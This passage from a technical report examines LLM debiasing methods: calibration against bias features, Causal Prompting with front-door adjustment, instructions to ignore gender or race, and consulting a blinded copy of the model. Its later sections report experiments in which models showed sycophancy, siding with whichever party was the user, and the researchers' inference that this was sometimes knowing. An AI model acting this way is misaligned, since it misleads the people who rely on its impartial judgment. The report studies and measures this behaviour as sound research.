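| Model | Three features: direct answer | Three features: with reasoning | Five features: direct answer | Five features: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.6% | 71.4% | 53.2% | 53.8% |
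| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5% | 81.7% | 54.7% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.7% | 87.9% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9% | 82.3% | 61.1% | 63.4% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls rapidly as biases accumulate. But every five-feature item includes the occupation feature, which comes with the pronoun question, while some three-feature items don't include it. Reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17 points on the three-feature items but by only one point on the others, and no model exceeded 66.7% on the five-feature items. We would expect this if many of the remaining errors were disagreements about the label, which more reasoning won't resolve.

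Disputed labels cannot explain all of the errors. The models also made more errors on contradictions than on entailments, and the labels for contradictions are clear because the premise contains the word "he". Those errors are better evidence that the models favour "entailment". Reporting accuracy separately for neutral items and contradictions, before and after CMBE, would show how much of the improvement from CMBE depends on the disputed items.

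### Do the gains hold for newer models?

There appears to be no published test of CMBE on a model from 2026. The later version of Sun and colleagues' paper keeps the benchmark but omits CMBE from its comparison of methods. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) compares its own method with eleven others, including CAL but not CMBE, on models including Qwen3.5-27B. Its tests cover stereotypes and reasoning, not inference shortcuts.

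The other methods' results in the later version suggest that improvements depend heavily on the model. These are accuracies on the five-feature items without solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | Uncorrected | Domain-context calibration | Batch calibration | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.2% | 39.8% | 41.9% | 38.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46.7% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 53.2% | 53.6% | 53.9% | 54.8% |

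Batch calibration improves Llama-3.1-8B by 7.7 points but the two larger models by less than one, possibly because the larger models give nearly all the probability to one answer. Subtracting 0.19 from an entailment probability of 0.99 doesn't change the predicted answer, so CMBE would have the same difficulty with very confident models.

A correction also has to be estimated again for each new dataset, model or prompt format. Bhatt and Ivanova tested whether RBCorr's corrections transfer, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and only 10% of transfers between models or prompt formats. RBCorr's corrections capture general label preferences, which CMBE's estimates also include, so CMBE's estimates probably transfer poorly too.

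Guo and Yuan's experiment with arbitrary label words shows that subtraction can fail to restore accuracy even when the estimate suits the model and the task. In 45 cases, a model gave nearly the same answer to every sentence. Batch calibration made the two answers about equally common again in all 45, but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores carried no information about the sentence once the model's general preference for one answer was removed. Contextual calibration repaired only 16 of the 45.

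### What a fairer estimate would need

A fairer estimate would replace the uniform distribution with the model's average output on rewrites of the same items that remove the feature but keep the correct label. Suppose that in the worked example, the model's output averaged (0.44, 0.30, 0.26) on the rewritten high-overlap items and (0.42, 0.30, 0.28) on the rewritten items with short hypotheses. The effects would then be (0.06, −0.02, −0.04) and (0.01, 0.00, −0.01), much smaller than CMBE's estimates. With the same weights, the corrected prediction would be about (0.43, 0.42, 0.16), and the answer would remain "entailment".

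"Entailment" may still be wrong. The model still has a general preference for it, which a separate calibration could remove from all items, including those without any listed features. Keeping the two steps separate would show how much each contributes. Both steps work better on log-odds than on probabilities.

For two features, four versions of each item are enough to check whether the effects add up. If $\bar{p}_{11}$ is the average output with both features, $\bar{p}_{10}$ and $\bar{p}_{01}$ the averages with only one, and $\bar{p}_{00}$ the average with neither, additivity requires:

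$$\bar{p}_{11} - \bar{p}_{10} - \bar{p}_{01} + \bar{p}_{00} = 0$$

Testing every combination of the five features would take 32 versions of each item. Some versions may be impossible to write, because a hypothesis with almost the same words as the premise usually has a similar meaning. A developer who only needs to correct one common combination could estimate its joint effect from two versions, one with all of its features and one with none, instead of estimating each feature's effect separately.

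An easier check would be a placebo test in which the researchers draw 15 label-balanced items at random, treat them as if they shared a feature, and subtract the resulting "effect" from every prediction. If benchmark accuracy rose almost as much as it does with CMBE, the gain from CMBE would come mainly from removing a general preference for "entailment".

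## Treating the chain of thought as a mediator

CMBE needs a list of bias features and access to the model's probabilities. In *Causal Prompting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a method that needs neither. They have the model write out its reasoning and treat this chain of thought as a mediator between the prompt and the answer. They then use front-door adjustment, which can recover a causal effect even if nobody has measured the confounder.

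### Back-door and front-door adjustment

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of outcome $y$ among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ if $X$ were set to $x$ in every case. In the forum example, $P(y \mid x)$ is how often posts become popular when their writers chose the female icon, and $P(y \mid do(x))$ is how often posts would become popular if the forum gave every writer that icon.

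The route from the icon back to the user's experience and on to the likes is a back-door path, meaning a path that starts with an arrow into the cause. Back-door adjustment compares cases with the same value of a measured confounder $U$ and averages the results, as in the invented inference data, where the confounder was the true label:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_u P(y \mid x, u)\,P(u)$$

Front-door adjustment is for confounders that we cannot measure. In the standard example, $X$ is smoking, $M$ is tar in the lungs, $Y$ is lung cancer, and $U$ is an unknown gene that may encourage smoking and also cause cancer. The method has three conditions:

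1. Smoking causes cancer only through tar.
2. Smoking and tar have no common cause.
3. Every back-door path from tar to cancer runs through smoking, so comparing people with the same smoking status blocks it.

Under these conditions, we can estimate the effect of smoking on tar directly, estimate the effect of tar on cancer among people with the same smoking status, and combine the two:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_{x'} P(y \mid m, x')\,P(x')$$

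The inner sum runs over smokers and non-smokers alike, whatever the value of $x$. Suppose that half the population smokes, that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs, and that the cancer rates are as follows (all numbers are invented):

| | Without tar | With tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 18% | 38% |
| Smokers | 42% | 62% |

Overall, 58% of smokers and 22% of non-smokers get cancer, a difference of 36 percentage points. For the front-door estimate, we average each column over smokers and non-smokers, which gives a cancer rate of 30% without tar and 50% with it. If everyone smoked, 80% would have tar, and the cancer rate would be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% = 46%. If nobody smoked, it would be 34%. The effect of smoking is therefore 12 points.

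This is the correct answer for the population behind the table, in which 80% of smokers but only 20% of non-smokers carry a gene that raises the risk by 40 points. The calculation never used the gene. *Reconciliation of back-door and front-door adjustments* (2024) explains why this works by starting from the back-door formula. Tar depends only on smoking, and cancer only on tar and the gene, so that formula becomes:

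$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_m P(m \mid x) \sum_u P(y \mid m, u)\,P(u)$$

Smokers and non-smokers together carry the gene at the population rate, so averaging over both groups gives the same result as averaging over the gene. Using only the smokers' row would have given 0.8 × 62% + 0.2 × 42% = 58%, which is the confounded figure again.

The conditions are demanding. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) discusses the statistician David Freedman's objections that the gene might also affect tar deposits and that smoking might cause cancer in other ways. According to *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints* (2022), data on smoking, tar and cancer alone cannot settle either objection, but a suitable fourth variable can make a test possible. An example in *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) shows that the formula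 can still be correct when the conditions fail, but then it needs a separate justification. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) reports that there have been few applications to real data.

### How Causal Prompting works

In Zhang and colleagues' graph, $X$ is the prompt, $M$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ is the answer, and $U$ stands for biases the model learned from its training text.

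To estimate $P(m \mid x)$, Zhang and colleagues sample 40 chains of thought for the same prompt. They train a small model, BERT-base, to convert each chain into a list of numbers that is close to the list for a rewording of that chain and far from the lists for other chains. A standard algorithm then uses these lists to group the chains into eight clusters. The chain nearest the center of each cluster represents it, and the cluster's share of the 40 chains is the estimated probability of that reasoning.

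The inner sum of the formula would require running the model with every possible prompt. Zhang and colleagues leave the question alone, because editing it would change its meaning, and vary only the demonstrations, the solved examples that precede it. Each demonstration contains a question with a wrong and a correct chain of thought. For each representative chain, they retrieve the demonstrations whose wrong chains resemble it most. They then ask the model ten times to improve the representative chain and give an answer. If $n_k(y)$ of the ten answers for cluster $k$ are $y$, and the cluster contains $c_k$ chains, the final score is:

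$$P(y \mid do(x)) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{8} \frac{c_k}{40} \cdot \frac{n_k(y)}{10}$$

Suppose there are two clusters, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the model answers "yes" with probability 0.3 after improving the first representative chain and 0.9 after improving the second. The score for "yes" is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the final answer is "yes". If all the original chains in the larger cluster had concluded "no" and all the others "yes", an ordinary vote would have chosen "no" by 60% to 40%.

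Zhang and colleagues report a real example in which a merchant can buy jewelry for $5,000, which should gain 2.5% in value, or electronics for $8,000, which should gain 1.2%. The largest possible profit is $125, from the jewelry, but LLaMA-3-8B often chose the electronics because they would be worth more in total, and answered $96. In an ordinary vote, 19 chains answered $96 and 18 answered $125. Causal Prompting scored $125 at 0.755 and $96 at 0.173.

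The printed details suggest that clustering, not the second step, reversed the result (this is this report's own analysis). Although 19 of the 40 chains answered $96, the clusters whose representative chain gave that answer contain only 7 chains. At least 12 wrong chains were therefore in clusters represented by a correct one. This is unsurprising, because the right and wrong chains contain nearly the same calculations. Weighting the representatives' original answers by cluster size would have given $125 a score of 0.825, so the second step slightly lowered that score.

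### Results on seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested three models released by 2024: LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. The table compares Causal Prompting (CP) with an ordinary vote among 40 chains. All figures are percentages of correct answers. For HotpotQA and MuSiQue, an answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly.

| Dataset | LLaMA-2: vote | LLaMA-2: CP | LLaMA-3: vote | LLaMA-3: CP | GPT-3.5: vote | GPT-3.5: CP |
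|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 31.9 | 36.5 | 82.4 | 88.0 | 80.2 | 85.4 |
| MATH (competition algebra) | 6.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 62.8 | 58.4 | 70.2 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 49.3 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 41.6 | 58.2 |
| MuSiQue (combining facts) | 31.2 | 34.7 | 41.4 | 48.1 | 46.3 | 50.1 |
| Sentiment towards a product feature | 53.7 | 67.6 | 75.9 | 79.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 |
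| Natural language inference | 33.6 | 50.8 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 66.9 | 71.9 |
| Fact verification | 72.2 | 81.1 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 82.7 | 86.5 |

Causal Prompting performed best in all 21 comparisons. It also generates three times as much text, because it produces 40 chains of thought and then 80 improved ones. But Zhang and colleagues report that it still did better on LLaMA-3 with equal compute, so additional sampling alone does not explain the gains.

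The method adjusts an answer only when the most popular answer's share of the vote is below a threshold. The table uses the best threshold for each model and dataset, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. If Zhang and colleagues chose these thresholds on the test questions, the gains are somewhat exaggerated. On the last three tasks, adjusting every answer made LLaMA-3 much less accurate than adjusting only some. Zhang and colleagues suggest that showing the model a wrong and a correct chain with opposite labels led it to reverse answers that were already right.

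The last three tasks include altered items that make shortcuts less useful. In the inference task, for example, the alterations add a meaningless sentence to the premise or replace a word with its opposite. A method that reduces reliance on shortcuts should help more on these items than on the originals, and this one did in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. For sentiment, LLaMA-3 gained 5.2 points over voting on the altered items and lost 0.8 on the originals. For inference, it gained 1.5 points on the altered items, which is only 11 of 754, and 0.5 on the originals. Altered items are also harder, which leaves more room for improvement of any kind.

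### Shorter sketches and a choice of adjustment

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models*, argue that Causal Prompting's graph is wrong for questions that come with documents, because the documents are a common cause of the query and the reasoning. They therefore use conditional front-door adjustment, which extends front-door adjustment by also adjusting for the documents.

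In *Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (January 2026), Li, Xu and colleagues combined the two versions in a method called ACPS. A small classifier sorts questions by type, and ACPS applies the standard adjustment to arithmetic and the conditional one to questions that need several pieces of outside information. The model writes a sketch of equations or linked keywords instead of a full chain of thought. ACPS samples nine sketches, groups them into four clusters and generates three answers for each, so it needs far less text than Causal Prompting.

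The results were mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B, ACPS scored 79.7% on GSM8K, compared with 69.7% for Causal Prompting. With GPT-3.5-turbo, ACPS did better on HotpotQA (61.3% against 57.1%) but worse on GSM8K (81.5% against 84.2%) and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (74.9% against 78.0%). The sketches usually had fewer than three steps, while ordinary chains had more than six on datasets such as HotpotQA. Replacing the sketches with full chains raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on three of seven datasets, including from 48.3% to 53.0% on MATH.

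Li and colleagues' baselines look too weak. In their tests, voting among Llama-3.1-8B's chains solved 30.8% of GSM8K, less than the 38.1% for a single chain. Zhang and colleagues got 82.4% by voting with the slightly older LLaMA-3-8B, a score also higher than that of ACPS. Li and colleagues' baseline scores could be this low because some answers were not extracted, so the reported improvements over voting are hard to trust.

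*Causality Meets the Table* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) also uses the front-door approach, for questions about tables, and *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for fairness in question answering. Whether the approach can remove bias depends on whether the causal graph is correct.

### Can a prompt and its answer be confounded?

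Except where a source is named, the criticisms from here on are the present author's own.

Front-door adjustment is useful only if something influences both the prompt and the answer. But a user or an experimenter chooses the prompt, and nothing inside the model influences that choice, so running the model on a prompt is already an intervention. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions* that if no confounder influences $X$, as in a randomized experiment, then $P(y \mid do(x)) = P(y \mid x)$ and no adjustment is needed.

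Bias from the training text affects the answers through the model's weights. The weights are the same for every prompt, so they cannot make two variables vary together. Similarly, if everybody carried the cancer gene, it would raise everyone's risk without creating a difference between smokers and non-smokers. The weights are part of the mechanism that turns a prompt into an answer, so changing what they do is a different task from removing a confounder.

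Zhang and colleagues also describe $U$ as a latent concept or an implicit reasoning result that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. But a model forms such a concept after it reads the prompt, so the arrow should run from the prompt to the concept. This makes the concept a second mediator, not a confounder.

Even a perfect estimate of $P(y \mid do(x))$ would keep the bias, because the effect of the prompt includes the effect of the bias feature in it. If a model answers "entailment" because two sentences share many words, the shared words caused that answer. An adjustment that treats the whole prompt as one cause can't remove their influence, because it doesn't separate the effect of the overlap from the effect of the meaning.

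The best reply is that the graph describes a population of prompts and answers, not a single run of a model. Many questions and answers in the training text have common causes, such as the topic or the writer's background. In SNLI, for example, the assigned label is a common cause of both the hypothesis's length and the recorded answer. A model trained on such data learns a confounded association. Front-door adjustment could then be an attempt to work out which answer would follow if the question came from outside that population.

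This makes sense of the graph but doesn't justify the method. The front-door formula would have to use the reasoning of the people who wrote the texts and the mix of questions they faced. Causal Prompting instead uses chains of thought written by the model and demonstrations from a benchmark. The common causes would probably also have influenced the writers' reasoning, which would violate the conditions for front-door adjustment.

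The later methods abandon this defense. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues both state that the query is fixed and can be treated as a constant, and Zhao and colleagues drop the inner sum from the formula for that reason. Without documents, what remains is just the ordinary probability of the answer:

$$\sum_m P(m \mid x)\,P(y \mid m, x) = P(y \mid x)$$

In the smoking example, this is the calculation that used only the smokers' row and gave 58%. With documents $e$, the shortened formula becomes $\sum_e P(y \mid x, e)\,P(e)$, which is a back-door adjustment for the documents but does not adjust for $U$. Li and colleagues also keep the documents fixed, so $P(e)$ multiplies every answer's score by the same number and cannot change which answer scores highest.

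### Routes around the written reasoning

The graph has no arrow from $U$ to the chain of thought, so it assumes that bias does not affect the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues omit this arrow for simplicity, and acknowledge that bias may influence the reasoning and that there may be other confounders. They defend the simpler graph by noting that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong only in the last step.

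One of the paper's examples is a problem about John, who sells Lego sets for $15 each to buy video games. LLaMA-3-8B correctly worked out that selling all 13 sets would bring in $30 more than he needed, which means he still has two sets. It then wrote that he had sold them all and answered 0. This mistake is in the written chain of thought, so if bias caused it, bias affected the reasoning. The example would then support an arrow from bias to the chain of thought, which the graph leaves out.

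The graph also has no direct arrow from the prompt to the answer. But the model can read the whole prompt when it writes the answer, so a bias feature can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that answers need not follow from the written chain and that stated reasons often omit real influences. This evidence motivates their method but contradicts its assumption that the chain carries the prompt's entire effect.

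Unlike a doctor studying tar, an experimenter can test this assumption directly by keeping the chain of thought fixed, changing the bias feature in the prompt, and checking whether the answer changes. Any change beyond the paraphrase baseline is a controlled direct effect, which front-door adjustment would miss.

The inner sum is also a problem because it requires every mediator value to occur with every prompt (see the reference page *Front-door Criterion*). Smokers and non-smokers can both have tar in their lungs, but a chain of thought about jewelry prices will almost never follow a question about Lego. Causal Prompting avoids such combinations by varying only the demonstrations, so a bias feature in the question itself is present in every term of the average, and averaging cannot remove it.

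### Causal adjustment or a better vote?

The method could still work for reasons other than its causal graph. To find out which parts matter, Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using LLaMA-3-8B:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| BERT-base without the extra training | 86.6 | 59.6 | 57.9 | 47.5 |
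| Randomly chosen demonstrations | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |
| Randomly chosen chains instead of clusters | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
| No weights in the final vote | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |
| Ordinary vote, for comparison | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |

Zhang and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that each part improves the causal estimate. Removing the weights causes the largest loss, but it gives a cluster with one unusual chain as much influence as a cluster with fifteen chains. An ordinary vote also gives more influence to more frequent reasoning, so this loss is not evidence for a causal adjustment.

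The result for random demonstrations is more informative. The formula averages over prompts, weighting each by how often it occurs, and random demonstrations approximate this better than demonstrations chosen for their similarity. Yet the similar ones work better, by almost ten points on MATH. The method is more accurate when it departs from the formula, as we would expect if the benefit comes from showing the model more relevant examples.

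Even with random demonstrations, the method kept about 90% of its advantage over voting on MuSiQue and two thirds on GSM8K. One likely reason is that every version in the table except the ordinary vote prompts the model to improve a draft and includes examples of corrected mistakes, with the corrections taken from labeled training data.

A fairer comparison would have the model improve each of the 40 original chains, using demonstrations retrieved the same way, and then take an ordinary vote. This also weights each kind of reasoning by its frequency, but needs neither clusters nor a causal graph. If it were as accurate as Causal Prompting, the gains would come from revision and voting.

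The comparisons also leave out sentiment, inference and fact verification, the three tasks with altered items, so they cannot show which part of the method reduces reliance on shortcuts. Even on those tasks, accuracy would measure bias only indirectly. A direct test would run all three procedures on pairs of prompts that differ only in a bias feature, such as word overlap, and check whether Causal Prompting reduces the feature's average effect on the answer more than the two kinds of voting do.

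## Telling the model to ignore a feature, and hiding it

Front-door prompting leaves the bias feature in the question and is meant to average out its influence. Two simpler remedies are telling the model to ignore the feature and deleting the feature from the text before the model processes it. *Prompting Fairness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) offers a causal account of why such prompts might work. It defines a decision as unbiased if it is statistically independent of a social category, such as gender, that should not influence it.

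One of their examples is a sentence in which a driver offers a teacher a ride "but she had an accident on the way". The driver is more likely to have had the accident, but a model may still link "she" to the teacher because its training text more often describes teachers as women.

### Regulating a pathway by selection

Li and colleagues trace such associations to selection, which can make unrelated things look related because some cases are more likely than others to end up in the data. Suppose two diseases are independent in the population, but a hospital admits only people who have at least one of them. A patient without the first disease must then have the second, so the diseases are negatively correlated among patients. Similarly, training text contains too many male CEOs and female secretaries compared with an imaginary collection free of stereotypes.

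In their graph of a model's internal processing, gender affects the decision through two paths. One goes through the representation of text that mentions gender, such as the word "she". The other goes through the representation of facts that don't mention gender, because the model already associates words like "driver" and "teacher" with gender. An instruction to ignore gender addresses only the first path.

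Li and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot set these representations directly, but acts as a further selection that can offset the one in the training text. To regulate a pathway is to make the representation on it independent of gender, given both selections. They propose three strategies:

1. Point the model to the gender-free fact, by telling it that a driver having an accident on the way is likelier than a teacher having one.
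2. Counteract the association, by telling it to assume that men and women are equally common in both occupations.
3. Steer it away from the explicit mention, by telling it not to use gender information.

A theorem states that the three together remove the bias completely. Let $F$ be the representation of the gender-free facts, $T$ the representation of the text that mentions gender, $A$ the gender and $Y$ the decision. Given both selections, the claim is:

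$$F \perp A \ \text{ and } \ T \perp A \quad \Rightarrow \quad Y \perp A$$

The proof has a gap, because $F$ and $T$ can each be independent of gender while the pair $(F, T)$ is not. For example, if $F$ and $T$ are coin tosses that always match for women and never match for men, neither alone reveals gender, but a decision that depends on whether they match reveals it perfectly. The theorem needs the pair to be independent of gender. Even then, it assumes that the prompts achieve their aim, which only an experiment can establish.

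### Dual directional prompting

The main experiment uses WinoBias, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by occupation. Half the sentences fit the gender stereotype and half go against it. The harder type of sentence requires knowledge of the world, as in the driver example.

Dual directional prompting, a method from Li and colleagues, first replaces the pronoun with each occupation in turn and asks the model which of the two sentences is more likely in real life. It then adds the model's answer before the original question, with a statement that both occupations are equally likely to be male or female. The table shows accuracy on the harder type for models available in 2023.

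| Model | Plain question: against stereotype | Plain question: with stereotype | Dual prompting: against | Dual prompting: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.0% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 94.0% | 72.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 2 | 67.6% | 92.1% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.5% | 98.0% | 94.6% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two kinds of sentence almost disappeared for every model except GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it fell from 15.5 points to 2.2, compared with 9.2 when the prompt instead contained 16 solved examples. But Claude 2's gap closed mainly because the model got worse on the stereotypical sentences, and its average accuracy fell from about 80% to 75%.

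The error analysis suggests that dual prompting works largely by hiding gender and having the model repeat the answer it gave without it. A model that does this has no gap, whatever happens to its internal associations. GPT-3, Claude 2 and GPT-4 gave the same answer to the original question as to the gender-free one in 95% to 99% of cases. GPT-3.5, which had the largest remaining gap, did so in only 87% of cases on the sentences that go against the stereotype.

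Instructions alone did much less. Without any help, GPT-4 answered the gender-free question correctly but the original one wrongly for 26.9% of the sentences that go against the stereotype. Telling it only that both occupations are equally male and female reduced this to 25.8%. Giving it only its own answer to the gender-free question reduced it to 5.3%, and doing both reduced it to 1.8%. Telling Claude 2 not to use gender information, with no other strategy, left a gap of 27.8 points, wider than the 24.6 points for the plain question.

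A second test used more than 16,000 questions from BBQ, a benchmark covering nine social categories. The context of each question contained enough information to identify the right person. Li and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two people with "Person X" and "Person Y", asked GPT-4 that version first, and then asked the original with an instruction not to use the social category. Accuracy rose from 68.4% to 97.6% for socioeconomic status and from 72.3% to 88.7% for physical appearance. But each question has "unknown" as an option, and accuracy does not separate stereotyped answers from overcautious ones. A model that chose "unknown" whenever a question mentioned sexual orientation would also improve under this method.

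The third test was DiscrimEval, the set of yes-or-no decisions about people. In all four models tested, showing the model its own answer to a version without demographic details reduced the gap between the most and least favored groups more than instructions alone did. No combination of prompts eliminated the gap. Some of what remained may come from the texts, which differ between groups in more than the demographic terms.

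### Asking what the model would have said

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, Christian and Mazor tested instructions against a stricter standard, the model's own answer to a blinded version of the scenario that mentions neither gender nor race and uses "they". They rebuilt 65 of the DiscrimEval scenarios from templates, so that versions differ only in the demographic words and the grammar that depends on them. Each scenario has a version for every combination of two genders and four races, which gives 520 versions in addition to the 65 blinded ones.

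The models were GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small enough to run on one graphics card. The outcome was the log-odds of "yes", the favorable answer in every scenario. Adding race and gender changed the log-odds by an average of 1.34 in Qwen and 3.85 in GPT-4.1, ignoring direction. An increase of 1.34 raises a probability of 50% to 79%, and an increase of 3.85 raises it to 98%.

Christian and Mazor then added instructions. They also showed the model a correctly redacted copy of the scenario in the same conversation and asked it to consider only that copy. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, described below, in which the models could consult a blinded copy of themselves.

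| Prompt | Distance from blinded answer: Qwen | Distance from blinded answer: GPT-4.1 | Consulted a copy: Qwen | Consulted a copy: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 | 0% | 3% |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 | 1% | 0% |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 | 30% | 24% |
| What would you have decided without knowing? | 5.46 | 9.24 | 8% | 35% |
| Consider only the redacted copy | 3.81 | 7.25 | not tested | not tested |

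All three instructions moved the answers further from the blinded ones, even though average differences between groups mostly shrank. Both models still favored Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen still favored women under two. When the conversation included the redacted copy, neither race nor gender had a statistically significant average effect.

Both findings can hold because they measure different parts of the same shift. Let $b_i$ be the blinded answer to scenario $i$, and $r_{ig}$ the answer when the person belongs to group $g$. The shift splits into a part that all groups share and a part specific to the group:

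$$r_{ig} - b_i = m_i + d_{ig}$$

A comparison of groups depends only on $d_{ig}$, while the distance from the blinded answer depends on the whole sum. Suppose the blinded log-odds are 0, and adding gender changes them to 1 for a man and 2 for a woman. The gap is 1 and the average distance is 1.5. If an instruction changes the log-odds to 5.4 and 5.5, the gap falls to 0.1 but the average distance rises to 5.45. Christian and Mazor found a shared shift of this kind in real models. When they asked what the models would have decided without knowing, both models became much more likely to say "yes", particularly in scenarios where the blinded answer was "no".

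Group effects can also reverse and then cancel out across scenarios. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favored men by 0.67 log-odds, but favored women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without information about the person's gender. In the same scenario, Qwen originally favored women by 0.22, but favored men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

The distances should be interpreted carefully because an instruction also changes the prompt. If the question about not knowing raised the log-odds of "yes" by 5 in the blinded scenarios too, the model could be ignoring race and gender completely and reacting only to the question's wording. Adding each instruction to the blinded text as well would separate the two effects, just as a paraphrase baseline does for a demographic edit. Even a large shift in log-odds may also have barely changed the probability of an answer if it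 was already close to 0 or 1. The results are strong evidence that these models cannot reproduce their own blinded answers, but weaker evidence about how many decisions the instructions made worse.

Related studies also find that simulating one's own judgment is difficult. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues asked models to edit inputs to change their own predictions, and concluded that these self-generated counterfactuals are unreliable. People have a similar problem. Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) found traces of overacting in the decisions of people pretending not to know something, although other participants could not detect the pretense.

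### Consulting a blinded copy

Unlike a person, a language model can have a fresh copy of itself read a text without the unwanted details. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool that sends a prompt of the model's choice to such a copy and returns the reply. They described the tool only as showing how the model would respond without the previous context.

As the table shows, the models used it in at most 35% of cases, and almost never when told not to discriminate. They also redacted imperfectly. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never named either in its request to the copy, but it left gendered pronouns in 33% of requests, and Qwen left them in 78%. Some requests omitted the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

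To find out whether a model would accept the copy's verdict, Christian and Mazor supplied a correct redaction themselves and inserted the reply into the conversation. They computed the final probability of "yes" from the copy's probability $p_b$ and the model's response to each possible verdict:

$$p(\text{yes}) = p_b \, p(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy said yes}) + (1 - p_b)\, p(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy said no})$$

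If the blinded copy answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the model answers "yes" in 95% of cases after the copy's "yes" and 10% after its "no", the model answers "yes" 61% of the time overall, which is close to the blinded rate. Both models matched the copy's answer in the great majority of cases. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than they were without any instruction, and no significant group differences remained.

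This success depended on the researchers making the redactions and calling the tool every time. A developer who can guarantee both could send the redacted text to the model and use its answer directly. The advantage of the two-step version is that the full model can override the copy's answer when the hidden detail matters, and the log records the override.

A second experiment tested whether instructions could override sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, each with both parties' accounts, and changed only which party was the user and which account came first. Making a party the user raised the model's support for that party by an average of 16.10 log-odds in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1. With instructions, Qwen's preference for the user stayed above 11. In GPT-4.1, most instructions reduced the preference to between 2.5 and 6.6, but telling the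 model not to be sycophantic produced a preference of 5.94 against the user.

For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict in 83% of cases when it favored the user and 76% when it did not, compared with 94% and 89% for Qwen. The overall rate of 85% reported for Qwen must be an error, since an average cannot be lower than both figures. Sycophancy was far lower than under any instruction but remained significant.

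Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. A more cautious reading is that the full model's prompt still includes who the user is, which can affect its answer directly even when the copy's verdict stays the same. The models also rarely used the tool well here on their own. Qwen almost never called it, and GPT-4.1 called it most often when it wasn't told to be impartial.

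### Newer models

Qwen2.5 and GPT-4.1 are no longer current, and newer models may be better at setting information aside. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with fictional characters. For example, the prompt contained a remark, marked as inaudible to the character the model was playing, about where an object was hidden. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so that Zhang could subtract lucky guesses.

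Eleven open-weight models repeated the inaudible content at a rate 72 percentage points above guessing, although most of them correctly stated that the character couldn't hear it. Five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were at most 9 points above guessing. But changing the prompt format raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points. Models stopped repeating the content when they were given only what their character could perceive.

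It is easier for a model to avoid mentioning a fact than to avoid being influenced by it. For example, an applicant's gender can lower a score without appearing in the answer. Zhang tested choices in four of the open-weight models, and changing the hidden fact shifted the characters' choice of where to search by 49 to 63 points. Zhang did not run that test on the proprietary models, so their success at keeping a fact out of conversation is little evidence that they would make unbiased decisions if told to ignore gender.

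### What survives redaction

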